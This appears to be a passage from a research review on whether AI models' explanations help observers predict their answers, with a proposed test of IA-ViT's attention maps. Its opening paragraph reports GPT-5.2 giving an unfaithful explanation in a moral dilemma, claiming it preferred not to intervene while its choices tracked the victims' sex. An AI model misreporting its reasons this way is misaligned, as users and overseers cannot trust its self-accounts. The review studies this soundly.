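Some explanations were bad, which the average doesn't show. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers were wrong even with the explanation, though some of them might have been wrong without it too. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of steering it into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and women, so that the car was heading for the women, it steered the car into the men.

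#### How much is specific to the model

A sensible explanation of an answer might help a student predict a model even if a different model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. G fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models, and by less for each of the other four families. They take these drops as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves.

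Little of the gain requires such knowledge, since the borrowed explanations delivered between 88% and 95% of the benefit. Part of the reason may be that observers without an explanation expect the model's answer to change too often. When the answer had stayed the same, one observer wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time without an explanation and 20.4% of the time with one. An explanation could correct that habit without revealing much about a particular model.

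The gain also varied by subject, averaging 42.8% on diabetes but 6.0% on moral dilemmas, where one Gemma model's explanations made observers' predictions much worse (−30.4%). Mayne and colleagues stress that an average does not guarantee anything about the worst cases, and that their models had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons.

#### When the altered question is too close

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran a similar test with three smaller models that answered questions about short passages. The observer had to predict a model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table gives the range of gains across the three models, in percentage points of exactly correct predictions.

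| Explanation of the original answer | Gain |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Top-ranked sentence from an attribution method | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Model's explanation after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Top-ranked words from the attribution method | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Much of the benefit from step-by-step reasoning again carried over to predicting other models. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points.

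The model's reasoning about the original question can also give away the answer to the altered one. In an example that Hong and Roth present as a success, the model had reasoned that the passage does not mention an Office of Eastern Medicine. The altered question asked when that office was founded, and the observer correctly switched to "no answer".

Following Pruthi and colleagues, Hong and Roth then trained students on the explanations and tested them without explanations. Only step-by-step reasoning helped consistently. For attribution explanations, gains on this test had a weak or negative rank correlation with gains on the observer test. An explanation's simulatability therefore depends on whether the observer reads it or learns from it.

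### How to test IA-ViT's maps

The CIFAR-100 experiment by Fernandes and colleagues provides most of what a test of IA-ViT would need. Researchers would freeze IA-ViT and use its predictor as the teacher. The student would be a separate vision transformer that never receives IA-ViT's features. It would learn the predictor's answers for a few thousand pictures, with an extra loss pulling its attention towards the interpreter's maps. It would then predict the predictor's answers for new pictures without maps, so it could not use a map as a code for the answer, as the guided network proposed by Wiegreffe and Pinter could. The test would also use only intact pictures, unlike deletion and insertion scores.

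The choice of test pictures would decide how much the result means. Suppose the predictor is model B, which answers "cow" whenever it sees grass, and the student trains on cows in meadows and camels in deserts. Without maps, it has no reason to prefer one rule over the other, so assume that half of such students learn to look for cows and half for grass. Assume also that students with maps rely on whatever the maps mark. Their agreement with model B would then be:

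| Maps in training | Cows in meadows, camels in deserts | Cows on beaches, empty meadows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% on average |
| Grass marked | 100% | 100% |
| Cow marked | 100% | 0% |

On familiar pictures, neither the true map nor the false one helps, because the student needs no help. On unfamiliar pictures, the true map gives the largest possible gain and the false map is worse than none. A test on Dog&Cat photographs would be like the test on familiar pictures, because a student could match IA-ViT's predictor almost every time just by recognising pets. The test set should therefore contain many of the predictor's mistakes as well as unusual combinations. Pruthi and colleagues took a similar precaution in a study with human students, choosing reviews so that the teacher was wrong about half of them.

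The test would also need other maps for comparison. Maps from an ordinary vision transformer that gives the same answers would serve the same purpose as the borrowed explanations in the study by Mayne and colleagues. If these helped the student as much as IA-ViT's maps did, the student would be learning about dogs and cats in general from IA-ViT's maps, rather than about IA-ViT itself. The comparison should also include the class token's attention in the extractor's last layer.

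Because IA-ViT's maps are made of attention, a student that learns through attention may make them look more faithful than they are. A second student without attention layers, such as a ResNet, could learn to predict the maps as an extra task, with random maps as the baseline. If neither student predicted the model better with IA-ViT's maps than with random ones, the maps might be unfaithful, or the students might have been unable to learn from them. Training more students on maps known to be correct for a predictor built to rely on grass would help distinguish these two explanations.
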